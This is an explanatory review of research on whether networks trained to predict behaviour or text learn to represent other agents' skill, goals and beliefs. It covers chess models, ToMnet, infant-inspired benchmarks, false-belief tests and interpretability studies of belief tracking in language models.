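| Two versions of one photograph | Noticing what makes a picture distinctive | Face and body units; removing the face units impairs some categories much more than others | Training on photographs without people |

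## Predicting what an agent will do

Many things besides people affect how a video looks and sounds. If the prediction target is an agent's next action, hidden traits of the agent matter much more. A network that predicts chess moves, for example, can do better by estimating how good the players are.

### Inferring skill from moves

Suppose strong players find the best move 80% of the time, weak players find it 40% of the time, and half of all players are strong. At the start of a game, the chance that the next move is the best one is ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.60.

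Each best move doubles the odds that the player is strong, because a strong player is twice as likely to find it. Each inferior move divides the odds by three (0.2 against 0.6). After three best moves in a row, the odds are 8 to 1:

P(strong) = 0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.4³) = 0.512 / 0.576 = 0.89

The forecast for the next move rises to 0.89 × 0.8 + 0.11 × 0.4 = 0.76. A network that still predicted 0.60 would lose an average of 0.08 bits on this move. Given each player's strength, it would save about 0.12 bits per move over a whole set of games.

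The target therefore rewards tracking the players' skill, unless the game record already lists their ratings. A running count of best and inferior moves would be enough to track it.

### A chess model that estimates skill

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained small language models on 16 million human games from Lichess. The models were trained to predict the next character of each game's text, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". The larger model, with 50 million weights, made legal moves 99.8% of the time. None of 100 sampled games still matched a training game by the tenth turn, so the model wasn't repeating memorized games. Linear probes on its activations identified the contents of each square with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for probes on an untrained network.

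Karvonen then trained a probe to tell whether White's Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength, was below 1550 or above 2050. It was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% for the untrained network. The untrained network's activity may preserve clues from the text, such as the choice of opening. Leaving out players rated between 1550 and 2050 also made the task easier. A probe that estimated the rating itself was off by 150 points on average, compared with 215 for the untrained network.

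To test whether the model uses this information, Karvonen averaged its activity over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak ones. He then added this "skill vector" to the model's activity, or subtracted it, while the model played the weakest level of the chess program Stockfish. Each win rate below comes from 5,000 games, with a draw counting as half a win.

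| Starting position | No change | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

The losses after subtraction are weak evidence by themselves, because many kinds of damage could make a model play badly, even though over 98% of its moves remained legal. Damage is much less likely to explain the rise from 16.7% to 43.2%, so the model could evidently play these positions better than it normally did. Karvonen suggests that the model predicts more weak moves because 20 random moves resemble the play of two weak players. The skill probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 such games as low-skill, which fits this explanation. But the probe could only output "low" or "high", so it may have output "low" for any strange position.

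Skill is a trait of the player, not a goal or a belief. Nearly all chess players want to win, so representing each player's goal would do little to help a network predict their moves. To learn to represent individual goals, a network needs training data from agents whose goals differ.

### ToMnet

Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues at DeepMind created agents of this kind for *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018). The agents move around a small grid with walls and four coloured objects, and different agents prefer different objects. A separate three-part network, ToMnet, observes an agent and predicts its behaviour.

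1. The *character net* turns the agent's behaviour in past episodes into a list of numbers.
2. The *mental-state net* combines this list with the agent's behaviour so far in the current episode and produces a second list.
3. The *prediction net* uses both lists and the current state of the grid to predict the agent's next action, the object it will collect and the squares it will visit.

Training adjusts all three parts together to improve the predictions. The names describe what researchers hoped each part would do, but training doesn't require the second list to represent beliefs or desires.

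The simplest experiment resembles the chess example. Each agent chose among five actions at random, with its own fixed probabilities. If an agent has gone left k times in n actions, the best estimate that it will go left next is

(k + α) / (n + 5α)

where α describes the population. In one population α was 0.01, and most agents strongly favoured a single action. One move to the left then raises the estimate from 20% to 96%. In another α was 3, and the same observation raises it only to 25%. ToMnet's predictions came close to the best possible ones, so it had learned how much to infer from a single action in each population.

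ToMnet also learned to take effort into account along with preferences. A fifth of the agents incurred a large penalty for walking, so they usually took the nearest object. If an agent had walked to a distant object instead of a nearer one, ToMnet predicted that it would seek the same object again from any starting point. If the agent had taken a nearby object, ToMnet's prediction was less confident, since the choice might reflect either a preference or the penalty for walking.

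### A false-belief test without words

Rabinowitz and colleagues tested ToMnet on false beliefs using an agent's movements, whereas tests of language models usually use stories. They trained agents that could see only the 5 × 5 squares around them and had to visit a marked square before collecting their preferred object. In 10% of cases, the objects changed places when the agent reached the marked square.

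In the test, the agent first saw its preferred object and then moved away to the marked square. If it saw the objects change places, it was much less likely to turn back. If it couldn't see the change, it headed back to where it had last seen the object, as Maria goes to the drawer for her keys. ToMnet received the state of the whole grid, including the change. A predictor that tracked only the actual state of the grid would have predicted that the agent would head for the object's new position.

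ToMnet predicted that agents would respond to nearby changes and largely ignore distant ones. It also learned from past behaviour how far different agents could see. But its predictions changed gradually with distance, whereas the agents' vision had a sharp limit.

The results were similar when ToMnet had never encountered such a swap in training. It may have learned that agents act on what they have seen. Or it may have learned that distant parts of the grid have little effect on an agent's next step, which would also explain the gradual change. A nearby swap hidden from the agent could distinguish these explanations. If ToMnet predicted that the agent would return to the old position, distance alone would not explain its success.

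### What the researchers supplied

Rabinowitz and colleagues argue that the false-belief result doesn't depend on a special feature of ToMnet's architecture, and that observing competent agents was enough. But both the architecture and the training data made the problem easier. ToMnet received every object's position and every action without error. The researchers grouped past episodes by agent, so ToMnet didn't have to recognise individuals. They also gave the network separate parts for processing an agent's history and its current behaviour, and ToMnet's predictions were best with both. Everything that moved by itself was an agent, so ToMnet never had to distinguish agents from objects.

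ToMnet's representation of character was also hard to read at first. In an experiment with three types of agent, the researchers found little structure in the character net's output until they added a penalty on how much information it carried. After that, some dimensions separated the types of agent and others separated their preferred objects. The output also separated agents that kept to the wall on their right from agents that kept to the wall on their left, a difference the researchers hadn't known about. Training ToMnet to predict actions was evidently enough to make it use this information, but not enough to make it store the information in a readable form.

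ToMnet needed labels to report beliefs explicitly, so the researchers trained the agents to report where they thought each object was, then trained ToMnet to predict these reports from the agents' behaviour. The researchers acknowledge that this method is unlikely to scale, because real-world observers rarely have such direct access to others' beliefs.

### Woodward's swap test

In 1998 the psychologist Amanda Woodward tested whether infants attribute goals to people or only expect familiar movements. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) describes one version, in which infants of five and nine months watched a hand reach repeatedly for a ball on the left instead of a bear on the right. The toys then changed places, so a person who wanted the ball would now have to reach to the right. The infants looked longer when the hand repeated its old path and reached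 left for the bear, which suggests that they had expected it to follow the ball.

Before the swap, predictions based on the goal and on the path give the same movement, as they do for a pedestrian on an open pavement. The swap makes the two predictions differ, as the barrier does for the pedestrian.

Infants' expectations also depend on who or what is acting. *Infants infer and predict coherent event interactions* (Theuer, Koch and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies of where infants look as something reaches for an object. From about seven months, infants look at the object before a hand reaches it, provided the hand then lifts it. They do the same for a mechanical claw only from about 11 months. Theuer and colleagues built a computer model that reproduces this order, but they labelled the events during training and gave the model an initial estimate of how agent-like each actor was. The model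 is therefore not evidence that prediction alone teaches a network to distinguish agents.

### The Baby Intuitions Benchmark

Gandhi and colleagues turned the swap test and related experiments into animations of simple shapes, seen from above. Each test begins with eight clips that establish how an agent behaves. In the preference task, for instance, the agent repeatedly goes to the same one of two objects. The objects then change places, and the model processes two endings. It passes if its largest prediction error is greater when the agent goes to the old location than when it goes to the same object as before. A model that guessed would pass 50% of the time.

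None of the 28,000 training episodes matched this test exactly. In some, an agent crossed the grid to reach a single object. In others, it consistently chose one of two objects right beside it. To pass the preference task, a model had to combine what it had learned about movement and about preferences.

Three networks based on ToMnet's design failed. Two predicted the agent's actions, and the third predicted the next video frame. The better action predictor and the frame predictor scored close to chance, mostly because they predicted that the agent would go to the nearer object. The other action predictor scored 26.3%, well below chance, because it predicted that the agent would return to the old place. All three did well in training, so they had learned the training tasks but not a notion of preference that carried over.

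Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022), in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, took a different approach. Their model starts with the assumptions that an agent has preferences among objects and moves towards its goal more or less efficiently. It estimates both from the first eight clips. If it started with no preference between two objects, for example, eight choices of the same object would raise the probability of that choice to 9/10. For a given goal, the probability of action a in state s is

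π(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

where Q is the negative of the total cost of reaching the goal after taking that action, and the sum runs over all possible actions a′. The parameter β is the agent's efficiency. At β = 0 the agent moves at random. At β = 1, an action that leads to a route of cost 5 is about seven times as likely as one that leads to a route of cost 7.

The model scored 99.7% on the preference task. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues gave it the exact positions of the objects and the rules of movement, and they tuned its measure of surprise on artificial examples. *Neural Reasoning about Agents' Goals, Preferences, and Actions* (Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling, 2024) left it out of the comparison because of these advantages. The model shows that assumptions about goals and efficiency are enough to solve the benchmark, but not that a network would learn them by predicting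 actions.

Later networks solved parts of the benchmark. The table includes two other tasks, which test whether a model attributes a preference only to the agent that showed it and whether it stops predicting efficient movement for an agent that has moved inefficiently.

| Model | Preference | Separate agents | Inefficient agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler action predictor | 26.3% | 48.7% | 73.8% |
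| Recurrent action predictor | 48.3% | 48.2% | 56.5% |
| Frame predictor | 47.6% | 50.3% | 50.1% |
| Video transformer | 80.8% | 49.2% | 34.1% |
| IRENE, by Bortoletto and colleagues | 48.5% | 74.9% | 85.7% |
| Bayesian model | 99.7% | 99.2% | 96.6% |

The video transformer's 80.8% shows that a neural network can learn, without the Bayesian model's built-in assumptions, to expect agents to follow an object. But the transformer didn't tie the preference to a particular agent. IRENE made that link more often but failed the basic preference task. It also received a description of each frame that already identified the agent. None of the neural networks in the comparison did well on both tasks.

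Infants do not pass the whole benchmark, despite its name. In *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) tested 11-month-olds on six of its tasks. Infants looked longer when an agent abandoned its usual object or took a needless detour, though the result for objects was only just statistically significant in each of two experiments. On the other four tasks, the infants showed no clear difference between the two endings. Stojnić and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that the infants had never handled a tool they were shown. The swap test is therefore a better standard for comparing networks with infants than the benchmark as a whole.

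### Adding a label for animacy

An agent's goal helps an observer predict its movement after a swap only if the observer knows it is an agent. To find out how much this knowledge helps, Treger and Ullman (2025, revised 2026) tested whether a concept that infants learn early makes later learning easier, in *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding*. Ullman had earlier proposed that infants use mover events to learn about hands.

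The researchers made short sequences of icons showing an actor and two objects. When the objects swapped places, a girl who had gone to a cake would go to the cake again, while a suitcase would repeat its path. One network turned each frame into words such as "cake", "bag" and "girl", and a second used the words to predict whether the actor would go left or right. In another version, the description also included "animate" or "inanimate", but the researchers gave the network no information about what these labels implied.

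The test used familiar actors with new objects. The network without labels reached about 80% accuracy with 320 training sequences and 87% with 1,280. The network with labels reached 100% in both cases. Replacing the words with arbitrary binary codes gave similar results, so the networks' earlier training on language doesn't explain the difference.

However, the label makes this task very easy. The objects change places in the last frame, so the network only has to learn "other side" for animate actors and "same side" for inanimate ones, which it can do without representing goals. The experiment shows that a label indicating which rule applies speeds up learning, but not that the network understands animacy as an infant does.

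In a second experiment, each sequence first showed what the actor did after a swap, then presented it with two new objects. The unlabelled network could in principle learn from this demonstration whether a new actor followed objects or repeated its path, but it reached only 65% on new actors, even after further training that included new actors. The labelled network reached 100%, but it received the correct label for every new actor.

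In a third experiment, both networks had to learn animacy from the frames, including two extra frames that showed whether the actor moved by itself. One network first learned to classify actors as animate or inanimate from 320 labelled sequences, then used the result to predict where they would go, with nearly perfect accuracy. The other had to learn the whole task at once. Its accuracy rose from about 60% to 74% when the researchers doubled its training data, and to 85% with the largest set. Dividing the task seems to have made learning more efficient, but more data narrowed the gap.

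All of these experiments are tiny. A network trained on a thousand icon sequences may not learn a distinction that one trained on billions of pictures and sentences would. The results support the claim that an animacy label helps when data are scarce, but they provide little evidence about whether large models need one.

### Current models on the swap test

Treger and Ullman also gave the swap test to eight vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text. The animate actors entered by themselves, while a pendulum pushed the inanimate ones. After the objects changed places, the models chose which of two pictures came next, so guessing would give 50%. Each model received 100 videos of each kind, and 200 adults each judged one video.

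The last column below is calculated from the other two. It shows how much more often a model predicted a repeated path for inanimate actors than for animate ones. A model that did not distinguish the two would score about zero.

| | Animate actor follows object | Inanimate actor repeats path | Difference in path answers (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 75% | 81% | 56 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 85% | 88% | 73 |
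| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63% | 90% | 53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84% | 58% | 42 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37% | 94% | 31 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53% | 50% | 3 |
| Qwen VL Max | 48% | 49% | −3 |
| GPT-4o | 35% | 60% | −5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 41% | 47% | −12 |

Qwen 3.5 Plus did at least as well as the adults on both kinds of video, which counts against the idea that a model needs separate training on animacy to pass the test. Claude Opus 4.6 did worse than guessing on animate actors. It chose the old path for 63% of animate actors and 94% of inanimate ones, so it was somewhat sensitive to the difference but had a strong tendency to predict repetition.

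The eight models correctly identified actors as animate or inanimate 98% of the time on average. Treger and Ullman conclude that most of them recognise animacy without using it to predict behaviour. That conclusion fits well with the results of the four models at the bottom of the table. The success of the others is harder to interpret, because the pendulum appeared only with inanimate actors. A model could have passed by learning that a pendulum pushes things the same way each time. Testing animate actors with an idle pendulum beside them would help rule this out.

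The test also can't show which part of a model's training taught it to distinguish the actors. These models learned from large amounts of text and pictures, which may have included descriptions of Woodward's experiment. Their answers are evidence of what large models can do, but not of what a model would learn from predicting actions alone.

### Knowing about an agent and using it

Newer models show a similar gap between recognising a fact about an agent and acting on it. In *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on a scene where a partition hides one block from another viewer, the director. If the director asks for the largest block, the model should choose the largest one the director can see.

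Without step-by-step reasoning, the models were right 71.3% of the time about which blocks the director could see, but chose the right block to move only 12.0% of the time. Seven of the nine models chose the wrong block in all 12 scenes, while Gemini 3.0 Pro chose the right one in all 12. When the models were asked first what the director could see and then which block to move, they chose the right block 59.3% of the time on average. Gemini 3.5 Flash went from none right to all 12, but GPT-5.4 still got none right.

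The same models also described animations in which two triangles seem to coax, mock or deceive each other. Other language models rated how much intention each description attributed to the triangles, on a scale from 0 to 5. All nine models scored below the adults in an earlier study, averaging 2.3 compared with the adults' 4.3. The models were closer to the adults on clips of simple chasing or following. But the models received each animation as a grid of 16 still frames, which may have hidden the timing that makes one triangle seem to tease another. Part of the gap could also come from the scoring, because human raters had scored the adults' descriptions.

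## Predicting text: representations of what others believe

A network benefits more from representing minds when it predicts text than when it predicts sound, motion or video. People write to achieve something, so the next word often depends on what the writer wants and believes and, in a story, on what the characters want and believe. Text also names mental states outright, in phrases such as "she was hoping", whereas a camera records only what people do. But naming mental states also makes shortcuts easier to find, because a model can often predict words about a belief from other words about it, without representing the belief itself.

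### Language models as agent models

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argues that language models sometimes infer partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of a text's writer and of the people the text mentions. He argues that these representations shape what the model generates, much as a writer's intentions shape her text. He doesn't claim that the models are human-like in general.

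His argument starts from how text comes about. A writer with beliefs B and desires D forms an intention I, which leads to an utterance U. The training data contain only the utterances, so a language model learns their overall probabilities:

p(U) = Σ p(U | I) p(I | B, D) p(B, D)

The sum runs over all combinations of beliefs, desires and intentions a writer might have. Different writers contradict each other, but most documents are fairly consistent, so a model can use the words so far to infer the writer's likely beliefs and use those to predict the words to come. A chess network can similarly use a player's past moves to help predict their next ones.

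Andreas demonstrated this with an artificial encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe the statements in set A, a third believe those in set B, and a third believe both sets, including the contradictions. Each article consists of ten statements by one unnamed author. If the two sets are equally large and don't overlap, an author whose first five statements all come from A is 32 times as likely to be someone who believes only A as someone who believes both sets. Authors who believe both sets will occasionally write five statements from the same set by chance, so after five statements no predictor could identify the type of author more than about 98% of the time.

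Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 such articles. A linear probe on its activity at the fifth token identified the author's type with 98% accuracy. When he started the network from its average activity on articles by A-authors, it generated A-type statements 89% of the time.

He also reviews a 2017 experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews. A single unit's activation predicted whether a review was positive or negative with 92% accuracy, although the network had never received the star ratings. Fixing the unit at a high or low value controlled the sentiment of the reviews the network generated. A character's false belief is harder to infer than a reviewer's attitude, because the text may never state the belief, while words such as "terrible" reveal the attitude directly.

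### The false-belief task

The story of Maria's keys is a false-belief task, a kind of test that psychologists devised to study how people reason about beliefs. BigToM, a collection of such stories for testing language models, includes one about a barista called Noor. She fills a jug with oat milk, and while she is busy a colleague replaces the oat milk with almond milk. In one version Noor sees the swap, and in the other she doesn't, so she still believes the jug contains oat milk.

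A language model can pass this test without tracking anyone's beliefs. Such stories are common in training data, so the model may have learned to answer with the object's old location whenever someone is away when it moves. That rule gives the wrong answer if Maria's brother phones to tell her where he put the keys.

A model may also just repeat a word from the story. Steele, Wen and Han (2026) tested this in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* with questions about what one character thinks another believes about an object's colour. A model with 3 billion weights scored 94% when the text mentioned one colour but only 28% when it mentioned two, below the 50% expected from guessing between them.

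Small changes to a story can also make models fail. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which Sclar and colleagues searched for stories that models get wrong. On these stories, GPT-4o was right 9% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B was never right. Both models are now old, and selecting stories they get wrong exaggerates their weakness. Adults also sometimes fail on altered versions of the standard stories. Scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence of how a model reaches its answers.

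### What models learn from text alone

Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, measured how far text prediction gets a model on its own. They tested 41 models with public weights, both base models and versions with instruction tuning, which is further training on following instructions. In each story, one character puts an object somewhere and another moves it, with the first character either present or absent. The text breaks off at "John thinks the book is in the" or "John looks for the book in the". For each of 192 passages, the researchers computed

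log odds = log p(old place) − log p(new place)

A positive value counts as predicting the old place. The passages mention each place twice and vary which comes first and last, so repeating the place mentioned last doesn't help. A model that ignored whether John was present would score 50%.

The 41 models averaged 56.4% accuracy, and the base and instruction-tuned versions of OLMo 2 13B tied for the highest score, at 74.5%. For 14 models, John's presence or absence had a statistically significant effect on the log odds, always in the right direction. Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points with each tenfold increase in model size, while instruction tuning made no significant difference. Predicting text is therefore enough to make a model somewhat sensitive to what a character knows.

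The 613 people who took the test scored 82.7%. For every model, John's presence still helped to predict their answers after the researchers accounted for the model's log odds. Trott and colleagues conclude that the language statistics these models learned don't fully explain how people reason about beliefs. The models had trained on far more text than a person encounters in a lifetime. But the largest had about 32 billion weights, so the result doesn't show how much a larger model could learn from text.

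The models matched people on a subtler effect. Both were more likely to choose the old place after "John thinks" than after "John looks for", and the effect in people was almost exactly in the middle of the models' range. Writers often use "thinks" when a belief is uncertain or wrong, so a model could learn the effect from the word alone.

Models do better when the text states who saw what. In a test by Steele and colleagues, Anna paints a cup one colour and Ben paints it another, and Carol sees only one of them paint. Three models with about 3 billion weights failed to track which painter Carol had seen, but three with about 7 billion tracked it reliably. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 made no errors. Trott and colleagues' stories are harder because the model has to infer from John's absence that he doesn't know about the move.

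Newer models still perform inconsistently on tests that require using knowledge of what others know or believe, such as the director task. Sahin and colleagues also cite a 2026 study of Decrypto, a game in which players must consider what teammates and opponents know. The language models it tested did worse than both people and simple programs based on word similarity.

### Decoding a character's belief

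Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, looked for representations of beliefs in Mistral-7B-Instruct. They gave the model BigToM stories, each followed by a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk". They trained two linear probes on each attention head, a component that moves information from one position in the text to another. One probe predicted whether the statement was true, and the other predicted whether the main character believed it.

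A linear probe could decode whether the statement was true from many heads. It could not decode the character's belief from most heads, but it did so with more than 80% accuracy from a group in the middle layers. Noor believes the statement if it is true and she saw the swap, or if it is false and she didn't. Either fact alone predicts her belief with only 50% accuracy, so a linear probe succeeds only if the model has already combined the two. The probe still can't show that the combination represents a belief, because the model might just reverse its answer when the text contains "does not see".

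The researchers also steered the model along several of the probes' directions while it answered questions about beliefs. For each story, they checked whether the model answered correctly both when the character sees the change and when she doesn't.

| Model and steering | Character sees the change | Character doesn't see it | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, none | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Mistral, random direction | 97% | 33% | 32% |
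| Mistral, towards "she believes it" | 96% | 30% | 29% |
| Mistral, away from "it is true" | 84% | 49% | 41% |
| Mistral, towards "she believes it, but it is false" | 85% | 66% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-7B, none | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-7B, towards "she believes it, but it is false" | 63% | 74% | 38% |

Steering Mistral towards "she believes it, but it is false" nearly doubled the share of stories for which it got both answers right, so steering did more than make outdated answers more likely. Steering DeepSeek hardly changed that share. It improved answers about false beliefs but worsened answers about true ones, so it may have done little more than make outdated answers more likely.

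*Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2024) extended the probing to 12 models from the Pythia and Llama-2 families. Probes on the first layers could usually detect whether a statement was true, but detecting whether the character believed it required probes on the middle layers. Probes classified the character's belief more accurately in larger models and in instruction-tuned models, and instruction tuning helped most in the smaller models. Trott and colleagues found that instruction tuning made no significant difference, but the two findings may be compatible, because a model can hold information that its predictions don't use.

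When Bortoletto and colleagues shuffled the labels, the probes' accuracy fell to chance, so they weren't succeeding by memorising examples. This control doesn't rule out that the probes relied on surface cues, such as the word "not", because shuffling also breaks the link between those cues and the labels.

The models' representations of beliefs also depended on wording. The researchers added ten random tokens, added a belief statement from another story, specified that the question concerned the end of the story, or stated the character's initial belief. Some of these changes lowered the probes' accuracy, even though none changed the right answer. A few extra words would hardly make a human reader lose track of Noor's belief. Adding a steering vector to the models' activity improved the models' answers on several tasks.

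### How a model looks up a belief

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced how language models, mainly Llama-3-70B-Instruct, answer questions about what characters believe. In their stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink. They found that the model labels each character, container and drink as first or second in order of appearance. It stores the labels of each character and container at the position of the drink that the character put in that container. When a question names a character and a container, the model uses their labels to find the drink's label, then uses that label to find the drink's name. The researchers call each of these two steps a lookback.

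An activation-patching experiment with two stories shows that the model uses a label before it retrieves the word:

- *Original.* Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model is to report what Carla believes is in the cup, so the answer is "coffee", the second drink.
- *Alternative.* Carla fills the cup with tea, then Bob fills the bottle with water. The answer to the same question is "tea", the first drink.

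The researchers copied the activity at the final position from the alternative story into the original. When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered "tea", so by then the activity contained the word. When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which is wrong in both stories. The activity in those layers evidently contained something like "the first drink", which the model looked up in the original story. The result held across 80 pairs of stories.

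Other stories state whether one character can see the other. The model stores this information at the sentence that gives it. When asked a question, the model retrieves information from that sentence and adds the observed character's actions to its representation of what the observer knows. Because these stories have only two characters, the experiments couldn't establish exactly what information the model retrieves in this step.

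This is stronger evidence than probing because it predicts specific wrong answers. But the containers' contents never change after someone fills them, so the main experiments trace whether characters know what is inside, not whether they hold false beliefs about it. Prakash and colleagues report that the mechanism also appears on BigToM, whose stories do include false beliefs. They studied only stories that the model answered correctly, so the mechanism may not explain its mistakes.

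### Separating belief from reality

Steele and colleagues studied texts in which a person's belief directly contradicts a fact. The texts have the form "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red", with the order of the two sentences varied. The model then completed either "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is". The main experiments gave base versions of Qwen2.5, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B a few worked examples first.

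The researchers searched for a small set of directions in the model's activity that controlled the colour in its answer. For example, when they copied the activity along these directions from a text about a red cup into one about a blue cup, the answer changed to "red". They called this set the value slot.

They found the slot by changing answers about beliefs, but it also had 87–95% of its usual effect on answers about reality. The slot therefore holds a colour without marking whether the colour is a belief or a fact. It also works much the same way whether the text states Anna's belief or the model has to infer it from what she saw.

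A second set of directions, which the researchers call a router, acts at the end of the question and selects whose version the model reports. To test it, they took part of the model's activity from a separate text about someone's belief about another object in a third colour, such as a green hat, and transplanted it into a question that the model would normally answer with the cup's real colour. The model then answered with the colour that Anna believed the cup to be, in every case and in all three model families. It would have answered "green" if the transplanted activity carried a colour. A corresponding router for reality had the opposite effect.

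Removing the belief router from OLMo-2-7B reduced correct answers about beliefs from 95.6% to zero, while removing random directions had almost no effect. This confirmed that the model normally uses the router. The experiments also show that successful probes need careful interpretation, because they can detect information that a mechanism doesn't use. In an instruction-tuned Qwen model, a linear probe at the colour word could tell with 100% accuracy whether the colour was a belief or a fact, but the value slot there didn't use this information to separate them.

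These texts are short and repetitive, and nearly all concern colours. One secondary control failed in the Qwen models, apparently because the transplanted activity was slightly unlike anything these models normally produce. The routers carried over from "believes" to "reckons" and "is convinced" in the one model tested for this, so they don't depend on a single verb.

Steele and colleagues report that the same arrangement handles counterfactual, fictional and past situations, which they study in a companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026). If so, the router isn't specific to minds, since a sentence like "In the film the cup is blue" also describes a second version of the cup alongside the real one.

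### False photographs and Python lists

Sahin and colleagues tested this directly by comparing beliefs with photographs and copies of Python lists, which can become outdated like beliefs but don't involve a mind.

| | Up to date | Outdated |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Alice sees Bob move his food truck from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane | Alice has driven away before Bob moves the truck |
| Photograph | A photographer takes a picture after the move | A photographer takes a picture before the move |
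| Python list | `b = a` makes b another name for list a, so b changes when a does | `b = a.copy()` makes b a separate copy, so b keeps its old value |

The questions ask where Alice would go to find the truck, where the photograph shows it, or what value b contains. The researchers mainly studied Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which has 1,920 attention heads. One head at a time, they replaced the head's output at the last position before the answer with its output on a different text, and measured how far this shifted the model towards another answer.

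Some pairs of texts had the same correct answer, but Alice's belief was outdated in only one. In one text, the truck moves from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane without Alice knowing, so she goes to Elm Avenue. In the other, she sees it move from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue, so she goes to Elm Avenue. If a head signals that her belief is up to date, copying its output from the second text into the first should push the model towards "Juniper Lane". That answer is wrong in both texts, so a shift towards it can't come from copying the second text's answer.

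The heads with the strongest effects on this test were in layers 29–35. Sahin and colleagues call them divergence heads because they signal whether a representation differs from the current state of the world. Pairs that changed the answer but not whether the belief was outdated mainly affected heads in layers 36–46, which retrieve the answer. When a pair changed both, the effect on each head was close to the sum of its two separate effects, with a correlation of 0.98 across all heads. The results in Google's Gemma-2-27B-it were similar.

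Mostly the same divergence heads mattered for beliefs, photographs and lists. Across all heads, the effects for beliefs correlated at 0.76 with those for photographs and at 0.87 with those for lists. The model therefore uses many of the same parts to answer questions about Alice's beliefs and about lines of code.

A shared head could still carry different signals in different tasks. To check this, Sahin and colleagues calculated the average difference in the activity of 22 divergence heads between outdated and up-to-date cases in one task, then used it to steer the model in another task. The table gives the effect as a percentage of the effect of a signal from the same task.

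| Source of the signal | Effect on beliefs | Effect on photographs | Effect on lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 100% | 68% | 36% |
| Photographs | 111% | 100% | 39% |
| Python lists | 75% | 23% | 100% |

The signal from photographs changed answers about beliefs slightly more than the signal from beliefs did. Even the signal from Python had three quarters of the effect. The same signals had almost no effect when assigned to the wrong heads. But the weaker results elsewhere in the table suggest that the three tasks share only part of the signal.

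The divergence signal seems to work partly by directing the later heads to the old or the new location in the text. When the researchers subtracted it on stories with false beliefs, these heads attended more to the truck's current location than to its old one, but the model's accuracy fell only from 96.9% to 94.2%. Adding the signal to stories with true beliefs reduced accuracy more, from 92.9% to 64.4%. Attention is therefore only one of the ways the model produces an answer.

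### Theory of mind or general bookkeeping

These results count against the idea that the model has only memorised false-belief stories, since a memorised story about Alice wouldn't help with Python. They also make passing a false-belief test weaker evidence of machinery for understanding minds. People may differ in this respect. Sahin and colleagues cite brain-imaging studies in which one region responds substantially more to false beliefs than to false photographs, though the region's role is disputed.

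But theory of mind is the ability to represent what others know and believe and to predict their behaviour from it, which doesn't require a mechanism used only for that purpose. A person who used the same reasoning for maps and beliefs would still understand that Alice was mistaken. Any system that solves the task must keep Alice's outdated view of the world separate from the world's current state. The divergence heads help to do this, so they explain part of the ability.

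The model also has to infer that Alice's version is outdated, which may require knowledge specific to minds. A photograph is outdated because of when someone took it, and a list because of a command. Alice's belief is outdated because she couldn't see the truck move and nobody told her. Sahin and colleagues intervened on individual heads only at the last position in the text, so they could have missed earlier steps where the model makes this inference. Prakash and colleagues found such a step for cases where one character sees another. The general machinery may therefore depend on more specialised inferences about seeing and knowing.

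It is also unclear how the divergence heads relate to the routers. Steele and colleagues changed whether the question concerned Anna's belief or reality, with the story held fixed, while Sahin and colleagues asked the same question and changed whether the belief was outdated. The routers may select whose version to report, and the divergence heads may indicate whether that version differs from the present one.

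A stricter test would use more than two locations and more than one mistaken person. Suppose Alice last saw the truck on Elm Avenue and Carol last saw it on Juniper Lane, but it is now on a third street. Both beliefs are outdated, so a signal that means only "outdated" isn't enough to predict where each woman will look. The model must also link each belief to the woman who holds it, as it linked Bob and Carla to their drinks. Sahin and colleagues haven't tested such cases, or stories in which a character changes her mind several times. They also tested only instruction-tuned models, so their results don't show whether the divergence heads come from predicting text or from later training.

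For now, the evidence supports a narrow form of belief tracking. The model can keep an outdated version of a fact separate from the current one and use the outdated version to predict where someone will look. This doesn't show that the model represents why Alice wants to find the truck, or what she would do if she learned that Bob had misled her.

### What a writer wants from the reader

Andreas's account also covers the writer's intentions. In *They Infer What You Meant*, Kwon (2026) studied messages in which someone shares something they have made and wants either recognition or criticism. The messages in each pair differ only in their opening and end with the same words, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." One sender is proud of the birdhouse, while the other asks for blunt criticism.

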